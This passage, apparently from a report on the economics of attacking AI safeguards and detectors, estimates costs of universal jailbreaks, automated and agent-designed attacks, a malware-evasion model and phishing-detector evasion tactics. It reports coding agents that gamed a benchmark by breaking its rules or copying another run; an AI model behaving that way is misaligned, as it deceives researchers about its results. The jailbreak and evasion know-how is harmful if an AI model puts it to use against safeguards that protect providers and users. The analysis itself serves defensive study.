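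If no candidate succeeds, the formula divides by zero. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with the largest number of successes that is still reasonably consistent with finding none. Suppose each of 1,000 independent candidates has a chance p of success. The chance that all of them fail is

(1 − p)^1000

This equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is no higher than about three in 1,000, and that an attacker would need at least 333 candidates on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost per candidate gives a lower bound on the average cost of a successful attack.

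The published bound is $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which the team found nothing. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and biology on Grok all have this same bound, although the models' fees differ. A random candidate on Grok received at least 40 attempts for about $3.65, or at most about 9 cents per attempt. At that rate, giving all 103 attempts to 333 candidates would have cost about $3,100. The $14,200 therefore looks like a common ceiling for the whole test rather than an estimate for each model.

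The bound also applies only to attackers who draw from the same pool of building blocks. If that pool contains no universal jailbreak for Claude, they will not find one however much they spend. A different method, if one works, may cost far less than $14,200.

Scoring errors may have contributed to the empty results in biology. Timm and colleagues used three automated evaluators and compared their verdicts with human labels for 600 answers. The evaluators wrongly accepted only 2 per cent of failures, but they missed 24 per cent of successes overall and 33 per cent in biology. If they missed a third of successes at random, even a candidate that worked every time would score about 67 per cent on average, below the 75 per cent it needed. The misses can't have been spread evenly, since ten candidates passed in biology on Grok 4.3. The safeguards were also stricter in biology, where Grok's and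 Gemini's systems blocked most plain requests before the model could answer. Still, the evaluators' errors probably make the two weaker models look somewhat more expensive to break than they are.

### What the price leaves out

The prices cover query fees and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Building those tools meant collecting and adapting the building blocks, writing the requests and checking the evaluators. If an attacker needed 200 hours for this work at $139 an hour, the rate for the hired experts in the prompt injection study, the work would cost $27,800, or 100 times the average price of a universal jailbreak on Gemini. It belongs in the fixed cost in the break-even formula.

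The price doesn't include lost accounts either. At 40 first-stage attempts per candidate, random search on Grok made about 635 attempts for each universal jailbreak, nearly all of them requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. On Gemini, it made about 2,200. If a provider closed an account after ten such requests and a new account cost $1, the attacker would pay an extra $64 on Grok and $222 on Gemini, roughly doubling the price. Identity checks could add much more to the price.

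In other respects, the test is stricter than an attacker might be. An attacker interested only in cyberattacks wouldn't pay to test four other domains, and one who needs three answers doesn't need a jailbreak that works on 54 of 72 requests.

The evaluators and human labellers checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate, so answers that looked useful could still be wrong. Timm and colleagues cite earlier research in which jailbreaks made models less capable, and newer work in which this effect disappeared as models improved. An attacker who can't recognise a bad answer may spend money acting on it before discovering the mistake.

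### What expertise adds

Random candidates succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time on Grok and 1.8 per cent on Gemini. With expert guidance, the rates were 77 and 46 per cent, about 12 and 26 times as high. To find one universal jailbreak on Grok, an attacker would need about 16 random candidates, but only one or two expert-guided ones. On Gemini, the attacker would need about 56 random candidates or about two expert-guided ones.

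Expertise can save at most $58 on a single universal jailbreak of Grok and $278 on one of Gemini, because that is what random search costs. At $139 an hour, those amounts would pay for 25 minutes and two hours of an expert's time. Someone who already has the tools and wants only one jailbreak would do about as well with random search.

Expertise is worth more when an attacker wants many jailbreaks. Suppose the expert spent a 40-hour week composing the 500 candidates, at a cost of $5,560. Each of the 385 that worked on Grok would then have cost about $14 before testing, and the same candidates could be used again on Gemini. Finding as many by random search would cost about $22,000. But few attackers have a use for 385 universal jailbreaks, especially if one fix would stop dozens of them.

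Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points as random search, but more efficiently. Across ten combinations of model and domain, five for Grok and five for Gemini, expert-guided candidates usually did well where random ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates (1 would mean identical rankings). The expert relied heavily on a few effective building blocks, while random search wasted attempts on some that had no effect or made an attack worse.

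However, the design of the test made this result likely. The expert had to use the same 67 building blocks as the program, spread evenly over the same 23 main strategies, so there was no way to try a new idea. The expert also couldn't see how a model responded before choosing the next candidate. The correlation shows that the expert was good at choosing among known techniques, but not whether experts would find different weaknesses if they worked freely.

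### The price of a crowd

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. One of them found a universal jailbreak, which in this trial meant one that worked on all eight of Anthropic's test questions.

At $139 an hour, 3,700 hours of work would cost about $514,000. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 an hour. The difference is the value of the labour that participants gave for free. A criminal group could get free labour like this only if its members also enjoyed the work.

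Later in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against helping with biological weapons. At one success per 3,700 hours, this would pay less than $7 an hour. An expert who charges $139 an hour would need to expect success within 180 hours to earn that rate. A bounty of this size therefore makes financial sense mainly for people who are much better than the average participant or already have a promising attack.

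Skilled attackers seem to account for much of a crowd's success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes contest figures for 4,508 participants, of whom only 1,179 broke a model at least once. Together they made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times. The average time across all participants is therefore a poor guide to how long a skilled attacker needs.

### Expert hours per jailbreak

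The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how long its own experts need to get past safeguards. Davies, who leads the institute's red team (a group that attacks systems to test them), gave several rough figures in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The last column of the table converts these times to costs at $139 an hour.

| Target | Time to find a universal jailbreak | Labour cost |
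|---|---|---|
| An earlier model | about 10 minutes, with a known public attack | $23 |
| A model released six months later | over 7 hours | over $970 |
| One model, biological misuse | about 5 hours | $695 |
| The same model, other harmful topics | about 10 minutes | $23 |
| Latest models from different providers | about 30 minutes to 5 hours | $70 to $695 |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the increase between the first two models as 40-fold and reports weaknesses in every system the institute has tested. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to developers' investment in safeguards. In contest data, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The difference between topics on the same model also supports Davies's explanation, since a developer seems able to make a jailbreak 30 times as expensive where it chooses to invest.

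Seven hours is far less than the 3,700 that the public spent on Anthropic's classifiers. The targets and definitions differ, and so does the attackers' experience. Davies's team had been doing this work for two years and could start with attacks it had already developed. The table doesn't include that preparation, just as FAR.AI's prices don't include the cost of its tools.

The institute's experts also automate some of their attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when one system refused a dangerous request, the red team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, which would cost about $830 at the same rate if one person did the work.

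On poorly protected models, expert labour and random search cost similar amounts. Half an hour of an expert's time is worth $70, while FAR.AI's average prices for random search were $58 and $278. On well-protected models, the expert seems much cheaper, at $700 to $1,000 compared with at least $14,200 for random search. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and dates.

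The person who wrote FAR.AI's 500 candidates was also an expert, but found nothing on the two strongest models. This may be because the expert had to choose every candidate in advance, while Davies's team could learn from each refusal. On well-protected models, learning from responses may matter more than whether a person or a program chooses the next input.

Attackers can break some models without an expert or a search. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of requests in every domain tested. Anyone whose task DeepSeek-V4-Pro can handle can therefore use it at little cost instead of attacking a better-protected model.

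### Adaptive search on exempt accounts

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an adaptive search that beat two leading classifiers. Beating one cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, and beating the other cost about $210 and took 800,000. The search took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. Both fees are far below FAR.AI's $14,200, although the classifiers were older than the models in FAR.AI's test.

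The exemption could matter more than the fees. A query cost about a twentieth of a cent in the first case and half as much in the second. Suppose that an ordinary attacker loses a $1 account after every ten flagged queries. Each flagged query then costs 10 cents, or about 200 times the fee on the first classifier. The total depends on how many queries the provider flags:

| Share of 660,000 queries flagged | Accounts lost | Fees plus accounts |
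|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | $330 |
| 1% | 660 | $990 |
| 10% | 6,600 | $6,930 |
| 50% | 33,000 | $33,330 |

Even the first row isn't fully realistic, because with a limit of 2,400 queries a day, the search would take 275 days on a single account.

The exemption matters mainly during the search. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, using it takes few queries and may require only a new account. A provider that relies on bans therefore has to catch the attacker before the search succeeds.

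Development is a separate cost. Three months of full-time work, or about 520 hours, would cost $72,000 at $139 an hour. If an expert could otherwise find each universal jailbreak in seven hours for $970, search at $330 would save $640 each time and break even after about 113 jailbreaks, which is more than almost anyone needs. If half the queries were flagged, the search would never break even. This comparison is only an indication, because the seven-hour figure comes from a different target.

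### Newer models

Gray Swan's tracker covers some of the models released since FAR.AI's test in July, but it measures how often attempts succeed, not what a universal jailbreak costs. In its November 2026 results, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent.

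If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 attempts to get one success with a chemical request on GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 on Gemini 4 Neon. At an illustrative 10 cents per attempt, that is about $7 and $2. These prices are much lower than FAR.AI's because each success may yield only one answer, so the attacker might have to start again for the next question.

In a public contest that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attackers needed about 330 attempts per success on the first model and about nine on the second.

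## Experiments on whether AI agents make attacks cheaper to develop

The query fees in these tests are small compared with the cost of the skilled work behind them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the institute's adaptive search, even with the institute's help. At $139 an hour, four 40-hour weeks would cost $22,240.

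Much of this work is programming. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues say that automated attacks on language models need extensive tuning, and that researchers often run them without adapting them to the defence they are testing. Adapting an attack means reading the defence's code, writing a search that suits it and working out why the first version fails. A coding agent, which can write and run programs, might do this for a few dollars. That would lower both the fixed cost of automated search and the break-even volume.

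### Breaking published defences

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break 75 defences, which are programs meant to protect image classifiers against small changes to a picture. Of these, 51 were real research code and 24 were simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images by no more than a fixed amount. It succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

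The table also includes later scores from the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025.

| Agent | Exercise code broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The exercises are short and clear, while the important part of research code may be surrounded by a thousand irrelevant lines. Most failures on research code happened before the agent could attack anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, could calculate gradients for 22, and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would be 31 per cent.

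Model fees averaged $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, or about $4 and $64 for each research defence broken. But people had already done much of the work. General-purpose agents broke no defences, so the researchers built a specialised one that divided the task into four steps. They also had to get the published code running, and most of it still failed after a few hours of effort. Three hours of that work at $139 an hour would cost $417, about 100 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fees per defence broken.

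### Agents that design attack algorithms

Earlier agents struggled to carry out known attacks, but by 2026 newer agents could improve on such attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave coding agents 33 published attack methods, the results of each method and a program for scoring new ones. Each agent wrote a variation, tested it and used the result to plan the next one.

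One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's freely downloadable filter for harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.6 developed attacks on it in two separate runs of 100 rounds. On 40 requests that the agent hadn't used in development, the best published method succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and the best methods from the two runs succeeded 75 and 80 per cent of the time. The agents also developed methods on unrelated models that worked in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best published method, after automatic tuning, reached 82 per cent against the same model. However, the injection only had to make the model print a single word.

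The agents depended heavily on earlier human work, making most of their progress by combining and tuning published methods. Opus 4.6 reached an error score of 0.12 (lower is better) with the full library of methods, but only 2.12 when it started with one older method and internet access. The agents also needed some supervision. In one run, after the agent stopped finding real improvements, it improved its score by breaking the test's rules, for example by using a longer attack text than allowed. A different agent began copying from a competing run on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop it and return to an earlier point.

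*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports a smaller advance by an earlier system, whose agent proposed an attack that succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for one of the human-written attacks.

*Claudini* measures computing effort in operations, with a limit of 3 × 10¹⁷ for each attack on the OpenAI filter. If a graphics processor does 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, an attack that reaches the limit takes about 17 minutes and costs about 56 cents. Each success would then cost $1.17 with the best published method and 69 cents with the agent's. An attacker would need nearly 300 successes for that 48-cent saving to cover one hour of an expert's time. The agent's algorithm is a technical advance, but it saves little money where computing is already cheap.

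These methods also need the target's parameters, so they work directly on downloadable models but only as transfer attacks on a model behind a service.

### Language models as attackers

A language model can also attack another model through conversation, without access to the target's parameters. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four models one set of instructions, then let them hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models without human intervention. The four models tried to get detailed answers to 70 harmful requests.

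The attackers succeeded on 97 per cent of the requests, but this counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a full answer. The share of requests on which at least one attacker succeeded was 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, 61 per cent for GPT-4o and 3 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 fully answered only 4 per cent.

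Hagendorff and colleagues call the method inexpensive. If a conversation cost 10 cents, trying all four attackers on a request would cost 40 cents. Each success would then cost about 44 cents on DeepSeek-V3 and $14 on Claude 4 Sonnet. The human-written instructions were a small but important contribution, because they suggested ways to persuade the target and the attackers added few ideas of their own. As an attacker, Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target, and it succeeded on only 13 per cent of requests across all nine targets.

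Much of the benefit comes from repeated attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) matched three attacking models against three defending models in 945 contests. The attackers succeeded in at most 1 per cent of contests in the first round, and in 8 to 17 per cent when they had 15 rounds to learn from the responses. The three attackers together found about twice as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, but they needed three times as many contests, or about 1.5 times as many for each different successful input.

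Results on defended agents are mixed. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a system that automatically generates prompt injections to suit each defence. In one test, the generated attacks got through four of five defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. But *APEX* (2026) reports that the developers of another defence tried the same system on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found little improvement over the original attacks. They caution that this result applies only to the combination they tested.

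### Outflank's malware model

The security firm Outflank gives the clearest budget for a complete project. In August 2025, it presented a small language model that writes malware to get past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial detector. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) reports that slightly more than 8 per cent of the model's programs worked without triggering an alert, and that each cost a fraction of a cent to generate. Much larger general-purpose models, including DeepSeek R1, did worse.

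Training took 69 hours on eight graphics processors. Avery (2025), who trained the model, put the cost at $1,350 in his talk slides. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) gives a total of about $1,500 and three months of work. If those months were full-time, the labour would be worth about $72,000 at $139 an hour, or nearly 50 times the computing bill. Avery didn't write any malware for the model to learn from, but he had to build a system that could run each program and score it automatically.

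Outflank then released the model, so the next user could avoid nearly all of this fixed cost. This saving may not last, because Microsoft can update the detector. Someone with the scoring system could retrain the model for perhaps another $1,350, but Outflank kept the training code private.

An 8 per cent success rate may also be a bigger problem in a real attack than in testing. At that rate, an attacker needs about 12 programs for each one that works. Avery tested his programs on his own virtual machines, where a failure wasted only computing time, but on a victim's network the first failure might alert the security team.

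Outflank has a commercial interest in the result. It sells evasion tools to companies that test their own security, and its account of the experiment ends with an advertisement for those tools. However, it released the model, so others can check its claims.

### Why flagged queries still matter

A lower fixed cost doesn't help an attacker if flagged queries make each further attack more expensive than hand probing, as the AI Security Institute's search shows. Suppose, as before, that an expert can find a universal jailbreak by hand for $970, one run of the search costs $330 in fees, and an attacker loses a $1 account after every ten flagged queries. The table shows the break-even volume for three development costs. The last row assumes that an agent does 90 per cent of the work of copying the method.

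| Development | Fixed cost | Break-even, no queries flagged | Break-even, 1% of queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of original research | $72,280 | 113 jailbreaks | never |
| Four weeks to copy the method | $22,240 | 35 jailbreaks | never |
| The same, mostly by an agent | $2,224 | 4 jailbreaks | never |

If 1 per cent of its 660,000 queries were flagged, the search would cost $990 per jailbreak, slightly more than the expert. The true share would probably be much higher, because the search looks for inputs near the point where the classifier's decision flips. The institute says a provider would probably ban ordinary accounts for so many flags.

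This protection is weaker when an attack needs few queries. The language model search that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran against AI agents typically took 13 to 82 queries when it succeeded. Even if the provider flagged every query, the attacker would lose only $1.30 to $8.20 in accounts at the same price. Better attacking models may also waste fewer queries. *GPT-Red* describes a test in which an attacker that refined its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Agents could therefore reduce the marginal cost as well as the fixed cost, though not the price of each flagged query.

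### Cheaper testing for defenders

Defenders can use the same tools, and they have made the largest documented effort. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that specialises in prompt injection, using about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. In scenarios from the later of the two Gray Swan competitions, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human experts had. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and no special training. GPT-Red also found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

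Few criminals could afford such a project, and they would have less access to the target model. GPT-Red could often observe everything the target did and the probabilities it gave to each word, and it was not banned for failed attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is its most robust model yet, but says the problem remains "far from solved".

In ordinary software, some agents are already better at defence than attack. *BountyBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that three commercial coding agents fixed 87.5 to 90 per cent of the flaws they were given but exploited only 32.5 to 57.5 per cent. The custom agents in the same study were about equally good at both. Weaknesses in a language model are harder to remove than a faulty line of code. When Jain and colleagues added a paragraph about where information came from to the defending models' instructions, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out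 of 270. The weakness remained, but an attacker would need about 57 per cent more attempts per success.

So far, the evidence that agents reduce development costs is stronger than the evidence that they reduce the total cost of attacking a well-monitored service. Agents help attackers most when they can practise on a copy of the target, as Avery did, or when the provider tolerates repeated failures. A large developer that tests its own models and bans suspicious accounts probably gains more from agents than attackers do. Smaller providers may not, because even if they buy the same agents, they still need someone to run the tests and fix the problems.

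## What attackers do to detectors in daily use

Researchers, contestants and paid testers carried out almost all the attacks described so far. Evidence about criminals has to come from deployed systems, where investigators find a suspicious page or email and try to work out how somebody made it. The best-known such investigation is the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who concluded that real attackers don't compute gradients. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would affect a model's score, and many laboratory attacks calculate or estimate one.

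### A month of doubtful phishing pages

The researchers searched the logs of a security company's commercial phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to check features of a page's screenshot, such as the logo and the login form, and calculates a confidence score for whether the page is phishing. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

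In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174. Two researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these and stopped after finding 100 that could be attempts to fool the model. If the other half were similar, the whole set would contain about 200 evasive pages. The other pages they reviewed had confused the detector because they looked unlike its training data, for example when a site had a new logo. The table shows the most common tactics on the 100 evasive pages.

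| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Less common tactics included patterned backgrounds and misspelt login words. The counts for all the tactics add up to 147, so attackers often combined them. Many of these changes stop software from reading the company's name in an image, a trick phishers have used for decades. Anyone with basic image-editing software could make these changes.

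### Optimised pages that the study could have missed

The sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had optimised a page so well that the detector confidently allowed it, the analysts would never have received it.

How much this matters depends on the kind of search. A program that receives only accept-or-reject decisions usually finishes close to the point where the decision changes, so the detector should have low confidence on many of the program's pages. An attacker who practises on a substitute model has reason to aim for a wider margin, because the target may score the page differently. Pages made this way are more likely to be missing from the sample.

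The researchers also judged the screenshots by eye. Many laboratory attacks change an image too slightly for a person to notice, so the researchers may have rejected some optimised pages along with the harmless ones.

Even a visible change doesn't show how the attacker chose it. A phisher may blur a logo out of habit, or because a program tried fifty versions and the blurred one passed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they could be certain only by asking the attacker. They also claim less in the body of the paper than in its title, describing the tactics as "unlikely to result from gradient computations".

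That weaker claim seems right, but it doesn't show that attackers work by hand, because non-adaptive search with simple image edits would leave the same traces as hand probing. The study is good evidence that simple changes get pages past a commercial detector's automatic decision, but it doesn't reliably show whether people or programs choose those changes.

Adaptive search would have been slow against this detector. To learn its verdict, an attacker had to subscribe to the company's product, visit the phishing page and wait to see whether the company added it to a blocklist. Each test also risked getting the page blocked.

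### Six thousand missed pages

A later study avoids the problem of looking only at doubtful pages. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected real phishing pages that security companies and others had reported between July 2021 and July 2023. They ran the pages through detectors from the research literature and examined 1,000 failures from each of six models, including pages that a model had confidently passed. However, the attackers had been trying to get past commercial detectors, if any, not these research models.

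Four of the models compare logos with a reference list. Of the 4,000 pages they missed, 2,402 had visible differences, such as added text, new colours or a missing logo. The largest group, with 458 pages, used outdated logos. These may not be attempts at evasion, since a phisher with an old template would produce the same page, and the detector would miss it if its list had only the new logo. The figures are therefore limited as evidence of what attackers intend.

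The other 1,598 pages looked similar to the genuine ones. In some cases the model detected the logo, but the match scored slightly below the required threshold. Involution, for example, requires a similarity of 0.7, and 62 of the 67 pages in this group scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Ji and colleagues say this could indicate adversarial manipulation.

This is possible, but one would expect near misses even without manipulation. When a model fails to match a near-copy of a logo, the score is usually just below the threshold. Criminals also had little reason to tune their pages to a research model, and a page tuned to a commercial detector wouldn't necessarily score just below the research model's threshold.

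The researchers separately tested their own attacks, made by altering the logos on screenshots of 110 brands' genuine websites and pairing the screenshots with lookalike web addresses. The table gives detection rates for two of the models.

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 24% |
| Optimised pixel changes | 59% | 21% |
| Blurring | 32% | 9% |
| Different colours | 18% | 12% |
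| Logo removed | 11% | 1% |

Deleting the logo worked much better than calculating tiny changes to it. The researchers had calculated those changes on one model and transferred them to others, which weakens an attack. But a phisher who can't query the target would face the same difficulty, and deleting a logo takes almost no effort.

### The cost in lost victims

A phishing page also has to convince the person who sees it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people. Half judged genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged genuine pages and evasive phishing pages, including some of the real phishing pages from July 2022.

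Participants recognised the real evasive pages as phishing more easily than the ordinary ones. The researchers also made their own evasive pages, using four kinds of change. Three of these fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing did, but the fourth, adding typing errors, fooled them less often. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than people reading their email.

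This loss is a cost to the attacker. If blurring a logo doubles the number of people who reach the page but halves the share who enter a password, the phisher gains nothing. An optimised change that people can't see would avoid the loss, which is probably the best reason for a phisher to pay for one. But the phisher can also avoid it by changing something visitors don't care about, such as the background.

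### Emails that passed every filter

Attackers may not need to alter the page if they can stop the detector from seeing it. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied messages that had passed every commercial filter at five companies in the travel industry. Between January and October 2024, staff reported 5,181 emails that analysts confirmed as malicious.

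Half of the emails contained no link or other web content, so a detector that examines web pages cannot catch them. In such an email, the sender might pose as a supplier's billing department and ask for a reply about an overdue payment. Another 1,551 emails led to working phishing pages, most of which imitated the companies' own login pages.

Of 1,267 messages designed to steal passwords, 943 (74 per cent) used Turnstile, a free Cloudflare service that websites use to keep out bots. Turnstile lets human visitors through but may block a security company's scanner, and then the image classifiers never receive the phishing page. The attacker doesn't have to send test queries or know anything about the classifiers.

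Other tactics were less common. At least 270 emails had a long stretch of irrelevant text after the fraudulent request, which may have diluted the suspicious part. Another 35 contained faulty QR codes that phones could read but two of three leading email security products could not. The makers of both products have since fixed the problem.

The tactic most like a laboratory attack was to shift all of a page's colours slightly, and 103 messages led to pages that did this. Boulila and colleagues think this could defeat tools that compare a page with a genuine one. As in many attacks on image classifiers, a person would hardly notice the difference. But the pages all used the same shift, so the attackers didn't need a new search for each page. Somebody may have found the right amount by experiment, or just guessed.

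The attackers used simple methods carefully. Half of the phishing domains were at least 24 days old when the emails arrived, apparently because filters distrust new domains. The median domain appeared in only one reported email, which gives a blocklist little chance to help. The attackers put their effort into the domain and into hiding the page, where a little planning could defeat several defences at once.

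The sample has the opposite weakness to the one from July 2022. It includes messages that the filters confidently passed, but only those an employee noticed, so it misses attacks that fooled both. The researchers also couldn't see inside the commercial filters, so they don't know which tactic got each message through.

### Delayed loading

*I can't recognize (yet)* (Yuan, Rado and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated another way to hide a page from a detector. Visual detectors work from a screenshot, and PhishIntention takes one after about two seconds. If the logo loads slowly, the detector may classify the page without it, though the visitor sees it moments later.

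Researchers made 880 versions of real phishing pages with delayed or blurred logos. When only a quarter of the logo was visible as the screenshot was taken, detection by PhishIntention and Phishpedia fell from 100 per cent to zero. PhishLLM, a newer detector, still caught 30 per cent. In a test, 247 participants trusted 70 per cent of the altered pages.

The researchers made the altered pages themselves, so this is evidence of what attackers could do. They reviewed 24 papers on visual detectors and found none that had tested such an attack. But criminals already use a related trick. Boulila and colleagues cite a 2021 study of phishing sites that waited a few seconds before showing their harmful content, because some scanners leave before it appears.

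Delayed loading doesn't depend on automated search either. The researchers found the weakness by thinking about how the whole detector works, and an attacker could use the same trick on many pages. The research detectors lacked some of the protections of a commercial service, which may check the address or return to the page later, so a detection rate of zero for one model doesn't predict the rate for a complete service.

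### Facebook's four layers of defence

On a large social network, an attacker may find it hard to reach the content model often enough to learn from it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence that Facebook uses against spam. Suppose that the scammer tries to post the parcel message there:

- **Automation:** The first layer checks whether a program is carrying out the action. It applies even to visitors who haven't logged in, and it stops attacks that query the system repeatedly over a short time.
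- **Access:** Posting requires an account. This layer looks for signs that the account is fake or stolen, or that the scammer obtained permission to post in some other illegitimate way.
- **Activity:** The third layer looks at how the account behaves, including how fast it acts, what mix of actions it takes and how it interacts with other users. Spammers have to behave differently from ordinary users to reach enough people.
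- **Application:** Only the last layer judges the content itself, using models that recognise things like nudity or hate speech.

An adaptive search tends to trip the first three layers because it sends many similar posts quickly, often from new accounts. The layers also share information. If Facebook suspects that an account is fake but isn't sure enough to block it, it can give the account a lower rate limit, which slows the search further.

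The early layers also make the feedback less reliable, because the scammer can't tell which layer blocked a post. A search that halves the remaining range at each step could discard the correct half after a single misleading result.

A search that averages many answers copes better, but it needs more of them. If the other layers block a share q of the test posts at random, the useful signal shrinks to 1 − q of its former strength. Random error falls only with the square root of the number of queries, so the program needs about

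1 ÷ (1 − q)²

times as many queries for the same accuracy. If the other layers block half of the posts, it needs four times as many.

If the early layers work well, most of the violations that reach the content models come from ordinary users, who have little reason to run a search program. The content models, which researchers attack most often, may therefore face few determined attackers in daily use.

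The study, which has a co-author at Meta, Facebook's owner, doesn't report how often each layer fails. A patient attacker can still post slowly from old accounts, as a person probing by hand would. The layers make automated search less attractive than hand probing, but they may not stop either.

### Interfaces that answer anyone who pays

A company that sells access to a model, by contrast, expects its customers to connect programs and send thousands of queries, so automation isn't suspicious in itself. The company can still check who its customers are and what they ask for, but every query that passes those checks reaches the model. The commercial image detector in the laboratory tests worked this way.

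In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI how many queries an outsider could send to their model. The answers give some idea of how common each situation is.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 16% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

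An attack that needs several thousand queries would be possible against at most about a quarter of these models. Most of the published attacks that Grosse and colleagues considered needed at least 100 queries. Companies were second least likely to set their limit between 100 and 1,000 queries, but an attack that needs 300 queries also works where the limit is 100,000, so the mismatch matters less than it might seem from the table.

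Outsiders can't query some detectors at all. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested attacks on models that detect intruders in a company's network traffic. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, but acknowledged that this is highly unrealistic because outsiders can't normally query these systems.

These differences in access explain much of the disagreement between experiments and field evidence. Phishers and spammers mostly face detectors that give feedback late, unreliably or not at all, so simple tricks that need no feedback become more attractive than adaptive search.

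### Whether businesses need robust models

A business may be wasting money by defending against optimised inputs if attackers rarely use them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most businesses don't immediately need robust models, which are trained to resist such inputs. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

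Their argument rests on a break-even calculation. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy A, that a share p of its inputs are attacks, and that every attack succeeds. A robust model has accuracy A − z on all inputs. If every mistake costs the same, and ignoring the cost of training, the robust model is worthwhile only if

z < A × p

If the undefended model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points.

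The result changes if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. When a successful attack costs r times as much, their general equation gives

z < r × A × p ÷ (1 − p + r × p)

The robust model can lose 8.7 percentage points and still be worthwhile if r is 10, or 48 points if r is 100. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return the money. The formula therefore supports their conclusion only where attacks are rare or cost the business little.

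They also argue that other measures can often reduce the risk for less money. A company can require a credit card before it answers queries, retrain its model regularly so that old attacks stop working, or add rules that don't depend on machine learning. These measures raise the attacker's costs much as Facebook's early layers do.

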